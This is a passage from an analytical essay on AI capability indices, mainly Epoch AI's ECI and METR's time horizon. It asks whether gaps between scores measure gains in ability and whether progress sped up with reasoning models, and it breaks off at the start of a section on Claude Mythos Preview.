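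Removing six benchmarks had this effect because a price index depends on how far apart models are in estimated capability. Average list prices rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, so the index's entire estimated fall comes from buyers getting more capable models for about the same money. To value that improvement, Zhu estimated how much more a model costs for each extra unit of capability. When the capability estimates were treated as exact, removing the six anchor benchmarks cut this premium by about half.

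A ranking can show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but not whether the improvement was large, or larger than the one before. Suppose one scale puts three successive models at 0, 1 and 10, and another puts them at 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the large jump comes at the third model on one scale and at the second model on the other.

Some distances on such a scale may still be reliable despite Zhu's result. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all the anchors and by 1.55 without the suspect ones, though the spacing between individual models changed. His method may also be more fragile than the ECI's, since it estimates the anchors first and then holds them fixed, so any fault in them affects everything else. His scale and the ECI have a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but by his own argument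 this shows only that they agree on the order.

### What composite scores predict

Composite scores are fairly good at predicting results on other tests. Kearns left out each of his 19 tasks in turn, estimated models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' results on the missing task to predict the stronger models' results. His method and Ruan and colleagues' method both predicted better than model size on all 19 tasks, with average squared errors of 1.2 and 1.5, compared with 3.6 for size. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The common factor therefore contains information that size does not. However, all 19 tasks come from one collection of multiple-choice questions, so this was a fairly easy test.

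Composite scores can fail to predict performance on less typical tasks. Zhu compared his capability scale with models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10, so a high composite score may be almost no help in predicting how well a model solves them.

Outside benchmarks, Zhu compared his scale with LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation across 69 models was 0.70. He gives this little weight because almost any competent measure of capability would pass this check. More capable models also have higher list prices. With all ten anchors, an extra standard deviation of capability typically went with a price 1.7 to 2.7 times as high, depending on the method. Without the suspect anchors, the price was about 1.5 or 1.6 times as high.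 This suggests that capability has commercial value, but more capable models are often also more expensive to run.

The ECI's closest link to practical work is its correlation with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI, the logarithm of the time horizon was highly correlated with the ECI until METR's tests became too easy for the best models. But METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that differ this much would rank similarly on almost any test. METR's tasks are also test tasks rather than ordinary jobs.

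There is much less evidence that composite scores are linked to economic effects. Epoch AI says researchers might hope to find a direct translation from ECI points to real-world impact, perhaps even to revenue. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AGI Score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion".

Research on practical uses also lags behind new models. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 12,668 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The median paper used a model about 10 ECI points below the best one available at the time of testing. In the minority of papers that gave a test date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Most applied studies therefore can't show whether the latest gains in composite scores have made AI more useful in those fields.

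## Whether equal gaps in score mean equal gains in ability

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI benchmark measure have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Reading this as faster progress in ability assumes that a point on the measure represents the same amount of ability in 2026 as in 2025. Anyone who calls GPT-5 a bigger leap than GPT-4 makes the same assumption.

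### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal measurement scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | Example | What it allows one to say about AI |
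|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race | GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 |
| Interval | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one | Degrees Celsius | This leap was bigger than the last, or progress sped up |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvin, minutes | This model is twice as capable, or capability is growing exponentially |

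If a scale is only ordinal, its numbers can be stretched in one place and squeezed in another, as long as no two models swap places. This is enough to change the shape of a trend. Here is one invented series of five yearly models on three scales:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Steady |
| Scale B (2 to the power of A) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Accelerating |
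| Scale C (base-2 logarithm of A) | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 | Slowing down |

Every row lists the same models in the same order. Someone who trusts only the order has no reason to prefer one row to another, so they can't say whether progress was steady.

Percentage scores have this problem too. A score of 57% is a little more than twice a score of 27%, but that ratio compares marks rather than ability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test has 50% more marks than one who gets 4, but few people would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at maths.

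### Where the spacing of ECI points comes from

In the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) makes the most thorough case against treating gaps between AI scores as measures of how much ability differs. Inferring ability from a score assumes that the score reflects what the test measures, and that what the test measures reflects the ability people care about. Both relationships must be almost exact for equal gaps in score to mean equal gains in ability. A ranking can be right even if both are loose, since a model that does better on a decent coding test is probably better at coding.

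In the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the logistic curve that links capability to benchmark scores. With a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. If the curve were replaced with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second rise would be less than a third as large as the first. Ho and colleagues fitted both to their benchmark data, and Lewis points out that the fits were almost equally good, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868 (1 would be a perfect fit). The data therefore don't settle which spacing is right.

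Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in practice, because most plausible curves would give a similar overall picture. A more serious problem is that the ECI assumes every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, and the only assumption is that more capable models score higher, the method becomes what psychologists call Mokken scaling. Mokken scaling can use messier data, but it only ranks models, without measuring the gaps between them.

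School testing has the same problem. To follow children over several years, testers combine easier and harder exams into one scale, much as the ECI combines benchmarks. Depending on the method used to combine the exams, children's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age, and there is little evidence to show which is right. The ECI also uses less data. An exam question bank may contain hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people, whereas the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks, and most models have been tested on only a minority of them.

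Benchmarks that all had the same discrimination could solve this part of the problem. A one-unit gain in capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, for strong and weak models alike. This is the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory. Its units are equal in that sense, but they measure success at answering questions, which is not the same as ability.

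In one of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will hire her nearly every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. A score calculated from these decisions would put Alice far above Bob in the first case and just above him in the second, although she is 10% more productive in both. Similarly, a model that beats another on 999 coding problems out of 1,000 may be a much better programmer or only a slightly more reliable one.

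The argument about ability is harder to answer than the one about curves, because better data would not resolve it. But it doesn't show how much the ECI distorts gaps in ability, and the distortion could be mild.

The GPT series suggests that the choice of scale can matter. In Ho and colleagues' framework, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many good models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled the effect, or that data on the older models were too sparse. Lewis thinks the spacing comes largely from the statistical assumptions, and so sees no reason to expect it to match people's impressions. Measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, the later gap is about 30 times the earlier one.

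### Human working time as a unit

That last comparison uses METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between a second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is telling which of four files is a script from their names, and one of the longest is making a financial testing program run 30 times as fast.

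They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted this curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. It has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by task length instead of inferring it from the models' results.

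For example, take a model with a horizon of one hour, base-2 logarithms and a β of 0.6:

| Length of task | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

This model can do hour-long tasks half the time, but it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks about five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

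The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. The measured increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore went from about 26-fold to 61-fold, although the models were the same.

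### One trend, straight in points and exponential in hours

Progress looks roughly linear on the ECI and exponential in hours, and the two results are consistent. If ten tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512, and each new model solves the next-longest task, then the share of tasks solved rises by 10 percentage points each time while the length of the longest solved task doubles. Lewis finds the same relationship in METR's data, where each extra 6% of tasks solved goes with about one doubling of the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* likewise suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy.

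The ECI converts into hours in a similar way. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the ECI, which would be 4.8 doublings, or a 28-fold increase. This is close to the 26-fold increase in METR's original estimates.

Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes more from people than from AI. As a task gets harder, the time a person needs grows exponentially, and less skilled people need several times as long as experts for the same task. Kwa and colleagues found support for the second point in a small set of repairs to METR's code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours only for a particular group of people. Choosing a slower group would multiply every horizon by roughly the same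 factor, leaving the doubling time about the same.

Lewis's most striking example compares two models released within a few months of each other: Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 719. If equal numbers of minutes stood for equal amounts of ability, this 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any step longer than one doubling on an exponential has this effect, because a doubling alone adds as much as the entire earlier total. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

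The 719-minute figure is itself very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often estimated their length rather than timing people on them. Lewis adds that on the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Even that seems too large for a minor update, so there is a good case for counting doublings rather than minutes.

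Even doublings of the time horizon do not always require equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the 61-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 probably took relatively little extra ability.

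Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's Rasch ability directly. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's usual chart, which has a logarithmic axis, may therefore be a better picture of how well models do on METR's tasks than of how many minutes of work they can handle.

### The case for keeping the units

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. In the statistical model, this means that on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 10 points multiply the odds of success by about 8, whatever the starting level. Epoch AI doesn't claim that everything people care about rises evenly with the ECI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that a moderate recent gain in ECI brought a big increase in the research work AI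 can do, so equal gains may differ a lot in value. Similarly, as one reader of Lewis's essay observed, cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, but scientists still find the kelvin useful.

The comparison with temperature has limits, because physicists can use a theory of heat to justify preferring one temperature scale to another, and no such theory exists yet for AI capability. The ECI's units are a reasonable convention for predicting benchmark scores, and the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is meaningful for that purpose. But the gap is weak evidence that ability rose by more than it had between earlier models.

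Human time has the advantage of meaning something outside the tests. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes it as a common measure for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much.

So far, the evidence from actual work doesn't fit this well. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026. Meanwhile, METR's studies of software developers went from finding that AI slowed them down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures for research tasks inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the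 extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the ratio is increasing, so useful hours may be growing more slowly than the exponential growth in benchmark hours suggests.

Lewis prefers money as a measure, with reservations. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would also matter for obvious reasons, unlike an ECI of 300. However, revenue depends on subsidies, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, so it may jump long after the jump in ability that made the increase possible. Extrapolating revenue can also mislead. Another reader of the essay calculated that Anthropic's revenue, on its current course, would equal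 the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### Breaks that a change of axis can't remove

A sharp bend in a trend is better evidence of a change in the rate of progress than a gradual curve is, because no smooth change of units can create or remove it. Suppose a score rises by 6 points a year until some date and by 14 points a year afterwards. Converting the score into hours multiplies the slopes just before and just after that date by the same number, so progress in hours is still about 2.3 times (14/6) as fast just after the date as just before it. By contrast, the steady acceleration of Scale B in the table of invented models disappears when one takes logarithms.

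This is a good reason to look for a break on several scales, as Epoch AI did with four measures. If a bend appears at the same date on scales with different units, a smooth distortion in any of them can't explain it. The bend could still come from one set of tests replacing another, and several scales may share that change. Lewis suspects this happened around 2024. The data also contain only a few models near any given date, so analysts have to estimate the slopes from longer periods, over which the choice of axis matters again.

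The order of the scores alone supports far fewer conclusions. It ranks the models, and it shows that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and any model that falls between the two. It cannot show whether the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because neither gap contains the other. It also cannot show how far GPT-5 was ahead of trend, because that requires extending a line into scores that no model had reached before.

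Counting places in the ranking doesn't help. Lewis imagines a company with a far better model in reserve. The record rises by one place if the company releases that model in one step, but by a hundred places in the same period if it releases a hundred small improvements on the way.

Durations are more useful than score gaps, because dates are on an interval scale whether or not the scores are. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 led for 104 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it, and Gemini led for 16 days before o3 did. Rescaling the scores without reordering the models would leave those durations unchanged, but it could change the finding that o1 improved on o1-mini by three times as much as Gemini improved on o1 (6.0 points against 2.0). A long lead could reflect a large jump, but it could also mean that competitors had nothing ready to release. Even the order of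 the models is sometimes uncertain. The 90% intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, so o1 may have kept its lead until o3 came out.

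## Testing the record for a break in the trend

The models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 have ECI scores but no AGI Scores. The table below lists every record model of that period, meaning every model that scored higher than all earlier releases. All the scores come from Epoch AI's data release of 1 September 2026.

| Release date | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
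| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 | +0.3 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 | +1.1 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 | +1.2 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed | +1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 | +6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | +6.0 |
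| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 | +2.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | +2.4 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0 to 151.3 | +0.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed | +2.5 |

The record rose by 23.8 points in ten steps. Just over half of the rise came from o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models to set a record. GPT-5 added only 2.5 points, about as much as o3 had added four months earlier. Comparing GPT-4 directly with GPT-5 makes the whole rise appear to come from GPT-5, although ten models contributed to it.

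Epoch AI puts the rate of progress for the best non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's gain would have taken 13 months. It arrived less than 3 months after the previous record, so it was between 10 and 11 months early. The gain from o1 would have taken 12 months but took 3, so o1 was about 9 months early. Together, the two models put the record roughly 19 months ahead of the trend.

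The intervals around these figures are wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 by definition, so o1-mini's interval corresponds to a step of 3 to 8 points, or 3 to 13 months early. The two steps combined come to 10.9 to 13.7 points, or 16 to 22 months, so the total gain by the end of 2024 is more certain than how much of it came with each model.

The choice of earlier rate matters even more. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.5 points in 112 days, or about 11 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini was only 4 months early and o1 was 3 months early. A period of 112 days is short for estimating a trend, but the rate of 6 points a year also has problems, which are discussed below.

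### A first estimate: a bend in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the ECI record had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, meeting at a single bend, to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that left the smallest squared errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
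|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement in fit must be large enough to justify the extra parameters. Two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, penalise each added parameter differently. Both favoured the bend, AIC by 13.5 to 1 and BIC by 5.7 to 1. If a bend and a straight line had seemed equally likely beforehand, odds of 5.7 to 1 would make the bend about 85% likely. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the record models, the bend scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

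The interval for the date ends in August 2024, a few weeks before o1-mini came out, but the speed-up may still be linked to reasoning models because the method may have dated it too early. The method requires the two lines to meet, so it can represent a bend but not a jump. In Epoch AI's later analysis, which allows both, the lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024. They cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that allows only a bend would therefore tend to place it months too early, even if the whole change came with reasoning models.

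One of the 17 points also has a doubtful date. The December analysis gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dated it to 24 May 2024. In the September 2026 release, the May version scores 127.2, which was not a record, and an updated version from late September 2024 scores 132.7. Dating this gain four months early, just after the estimated bend, may also have shifted that estimate earlier.

The early data are weaker still, because four of the 17 records predate GPT-4 and few modern benchmarks include models that old. For one of these records, Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022), the 90% interval runs from 94 to 127, which is wider than the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI advised caution with estimates for models from before 2023, but found that leaving those models out did not substantially change its conclusions.

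Ho and colleagues show how easily this kind of search can find a break that isn't there. They ran a similar procedure on much the same data and also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They then ran the procedure on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the probability of a real break is 50% beforehand and the procedure detects every real one, a reported acceleration raises that probability only to 72%.

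Searching for the date that best fits a break in the trend can produce false alarms. If an analyst tries ten dates and each has a 5% chance of looking like a break by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

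### Eight curves, tested on later data

The December analysis compared the bend only with a single straight line. If progress had been accelerating smoothly all along, two lines would have beaten one even though no break had occurred. Epoch AI's study of April 2026 therefore compared eight curves on four measures of capability:

| Measure | What it is based on | Sign of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
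| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 (March 2022) added | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks, by how long they take people | Yes |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No |

The first curve was a single straight line. The second was two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so it could show both a jump and a change of slope. The third was a line with at most one bend, at a date fitted to the data. The other five accelerated smoothly, from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

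To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured how well it predicted the scores of later models. It then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Predictive accuracy is a much better test than closeness of fit, because a curve flexible enough to match all the random variation in past scores usually predicts badly.

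Across the three measures that showed acceleration, the two separate lines did best. They showed both a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models.

The study supports an acceleration more strongly than it supports the two-line shape. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact form of growth. To test the ranking, it removed one observation, or a block of 10% of the data, at a time and checked whether another curve ranked first. It describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

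Hindsight also gives the two lines some advantage. By April 2026, it was well known that reasoning models had done well, so separating them from other models was an obvious choice. Testing on later data guards against a curve that fits the past too closely, but not against categories chosen with knowledge of the outcome.

The results may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The measures also overlap, since several of the mathematics benchmarks are part of the ECI, so the three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

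*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with another shape, the sum of two S-curves. One represents the ability of the underlying models and was steepest on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models came out. The other represents reasoning and had not reached its steepest point as of February 2026. Like Epoch AI, the paper attributes most of the recent gains to reasoning, but it predicts that progress will slow unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Its curve fits better than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters and was tested on the same data used to fit it, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

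### Dividing up the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores rose by 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The reasoning trend line is based on 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the non-reasoning line on 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line is at 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend.

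These lines give a rough breakdown of the rise from one model to the other. The older rate, 6.4 points a year before rounding, gives about 15 points over 29 months. The jump in September 2024 adds nearly 5, and the faster pace over the following 11 months adds another 7. The total is 27 points rather than 24 because GPT-4 scored about 3 points above its own line. By this estimate, more than half of the 27 points would have come anyway at the earlier pace, and the change in slope contributed more than the jump.

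The lines also come with a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. When o1-mini came out with a score of 136.6, the top of this range for non-reasoning models was about 137.7, so that model alone was not clearly out of line with the earlier trend. By December, the top of the range had risen to about 139.2. The case for a jump became strong only with o1, whose whole interval was above that.

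The earlier pace, which this division treats as steady, was uneven. The best non-reasoning score rose 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus and 11.1 points in the next year, to GPT-4.5. The rate of 6 points a year is the average of a nearly flat year and a steep one. Reasoning models improved only about a quarter faster than non-reasoning models did in the steep year.

Non-reasoning models may have sped up because developers trained them with some of the same new data and methods as reasoning models, in which case the split between the two kinds understates a broader change. GPT-4's score may also be too high, which would make the first year look slower than it was. If GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval, the record rose by 7 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of 3. Much of the contrast between slow and fast progress therefore depends on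 this one uncertain score.

### What a series of records leaves out

All these analyses rely mainly on record models, which are useful for tracking the best available AI but complicate the statistics. A record is the highest of many scores, so it tends to include some good luck. Suppose several models are equally capable and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two will score about 1 point too high on average, and the best of ten about 3 points. If developers release ten such models instead of two, the record can therefore rise by 2 points even though none of the models is more capable.

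A record also depends on when a company chooses to release a model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, while the models that have led since held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The list of records can't show whether a gap came from a pause in research or from developers holding back finished models.

Some records are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points in February 2024, but both scores have intervals several points wide, so it may not have taken the lead. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a new record, and notes that several leads would have lasted longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

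Finally, a fit that weights every record equally gives more total weight to periods with more records. In the table above, the first 12 months contain two record models and the last 11 months contain six, so the earlier period has a third as much weight as the later one.

Epoch AI dealt with much of this by preparing the data in four ways. The first used only record scores. The second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which excludes minor variants. The third used the best available score on each day, so a score that led for a long time counts for every day it led. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records and read off a value for each day.

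The last two methods can represent the same jump quite differently. On 1 August 2024, halfway between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, the best available score was 130. The line between the two models gives 133.3 for that day because it spreads o1-mini's gain over the time between the releases. Using the line avoids mistaking frequent releases for fast progress, but it also makes a sudden jump look gradual.

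Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods, so release frequency alone probably didn't cause the acceleration. But counting the scores differently doesn't make them more accurate. GPT-4's interval would be just as wide under all four methods, and any model that a company never released would still be missing.

### Faster progress or different tests

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis proposes that the tests, rather than the pace of progress, changed in 2024. Researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems around the time reasoning models appeared. If these benchmarks measure what reasoning models are best at, they could make steady improvement look like acceleration.

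Changing the weights in an index can bend its trend upwards even if no ability is improving faster. Suppose models gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in reasoning, at constant rates. An index that gives knowledge 90% of the weight and reasoning 10% will rise by 6 points a year. If new tests change the weights to 50% each, the index will rise by 10 points a year from then on.

Nobody sets such weights in the ECI, but the choice of benchmarks can have the same effect. The fit assumes that all the benchmarks measure one ability. If the newer ones measure a somewhat different mixture of abilities, the fit may count a strength in reasoning as a general strength. Higher discrimination alone would not cause this, because the fit already allows for it.

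Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ratio is about 2 without a statistical adjustment that pulls all the discriminations towards zero. This is consistent with newer benchmarks being better at separating reasoning models from each other.

The other measures fit Lewis's explanation loosely. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, has a low discrimination and, as a single test, didn't switch from old benchmarks to new ones. In the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30 to 40% lower than that of the later tests. Lewis also thinks the bend in that index looks smaller than the one in the ECI, although he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

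METR's time horizon uses the same tasks for old and new models, but it may not be independent evidence of a break in the trend, because those tasks come mainly from two sets. SWAA consists of single software actions that take people seconds, and HCAST consists of longer jobs. SWAA makes up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, and Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models have solved that quarter and move on to HCAST. HCAST jobs resemble chains of short actions, so success on them rises more steeply as models become more reliable at each action. A constant rate of improvement could therefore look faster once models reached HCAST.

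An oddity in METR's results supports the idea that the two sets behave differently. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%, even though a model that passes more tasks should not be rated less capable. Lewis says this happens because METR fits one curve to both sets. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

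Lewis calls his own case "far from conclusive". The benchmarks may have become more discriminating and the ECI may have corrected for this properly, in which case the acceleration it shows is real. The older benchmarks may also have low discriminations because most of the models tested on them scored close to full marks, or because there was too little data to fit a curve. Lewis looked up some of the release dates himself, and the start of 2024 is an arbitrary place to divide the benchmarks. He also didn't refit the ECI separately on older and newer benchmarks. If he had, each half would have had so little data that noise might have hidden even a real acceleration.

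Epoch AI's checks don't settle the matter either. A curve's success in predicting later scores is good evidence that the pattern lasted, but a pattern caused by a change of tests would also last, since the later scores come from the newer tests. Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence if they all switched to harder reasoning tasks at about the same time.

WeirdML should be the most informative measure because one test covers the whole period, but its straight line has three possible explanations. Lewis attributes it to the test staying the same. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, is unlike the settings where developers have focused their reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break might not show. A better check would be to run models from 2023 to 2026 on one large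 and varied set of tasks, none of them too easy or too hard for most of the models.

Models released at about the same time mostly face the same generation of tests, so comparing them offers a partial check on the effect of changing tests. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further to reason, was released less than four weeks later and scored 139.7. A change of tests over time can hardly explain this 6.6-point gap. Tests that favour reasoning could still have widened the gap, and the comparison is more relevant to the jump in level than to the faster pace afterwards.

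Lewis and Epoch AI therefore disagree less than it seems. Both accept that reasoning models were much better at the kind of problem in the newer benchmarks. The evidence for a break in that kind of ability is fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that AI in general began to improve two to three times as fast.

A measure from outside this family of tests puts the break at a different time. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts. To find a break, it tries each release date that leaves at least three models on either side, fits a line to each part of the record, and keeps the date at which using two lines instead of one most improves the fit. For models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, the break in its main trend comes in December 2025, more than a year after the first reasoning models. The procedure finds only the strongest break,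 so there may have been a smaller one in 2024.

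## What a single model above the trend shows

When progress speeds up, the first evidence is usually one model that scores well above the trend line for earlier models. A one-off jump or luck would look the same on the day of release. Two Anthropic models scored well above the trend in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

### Claude Mythos Preview

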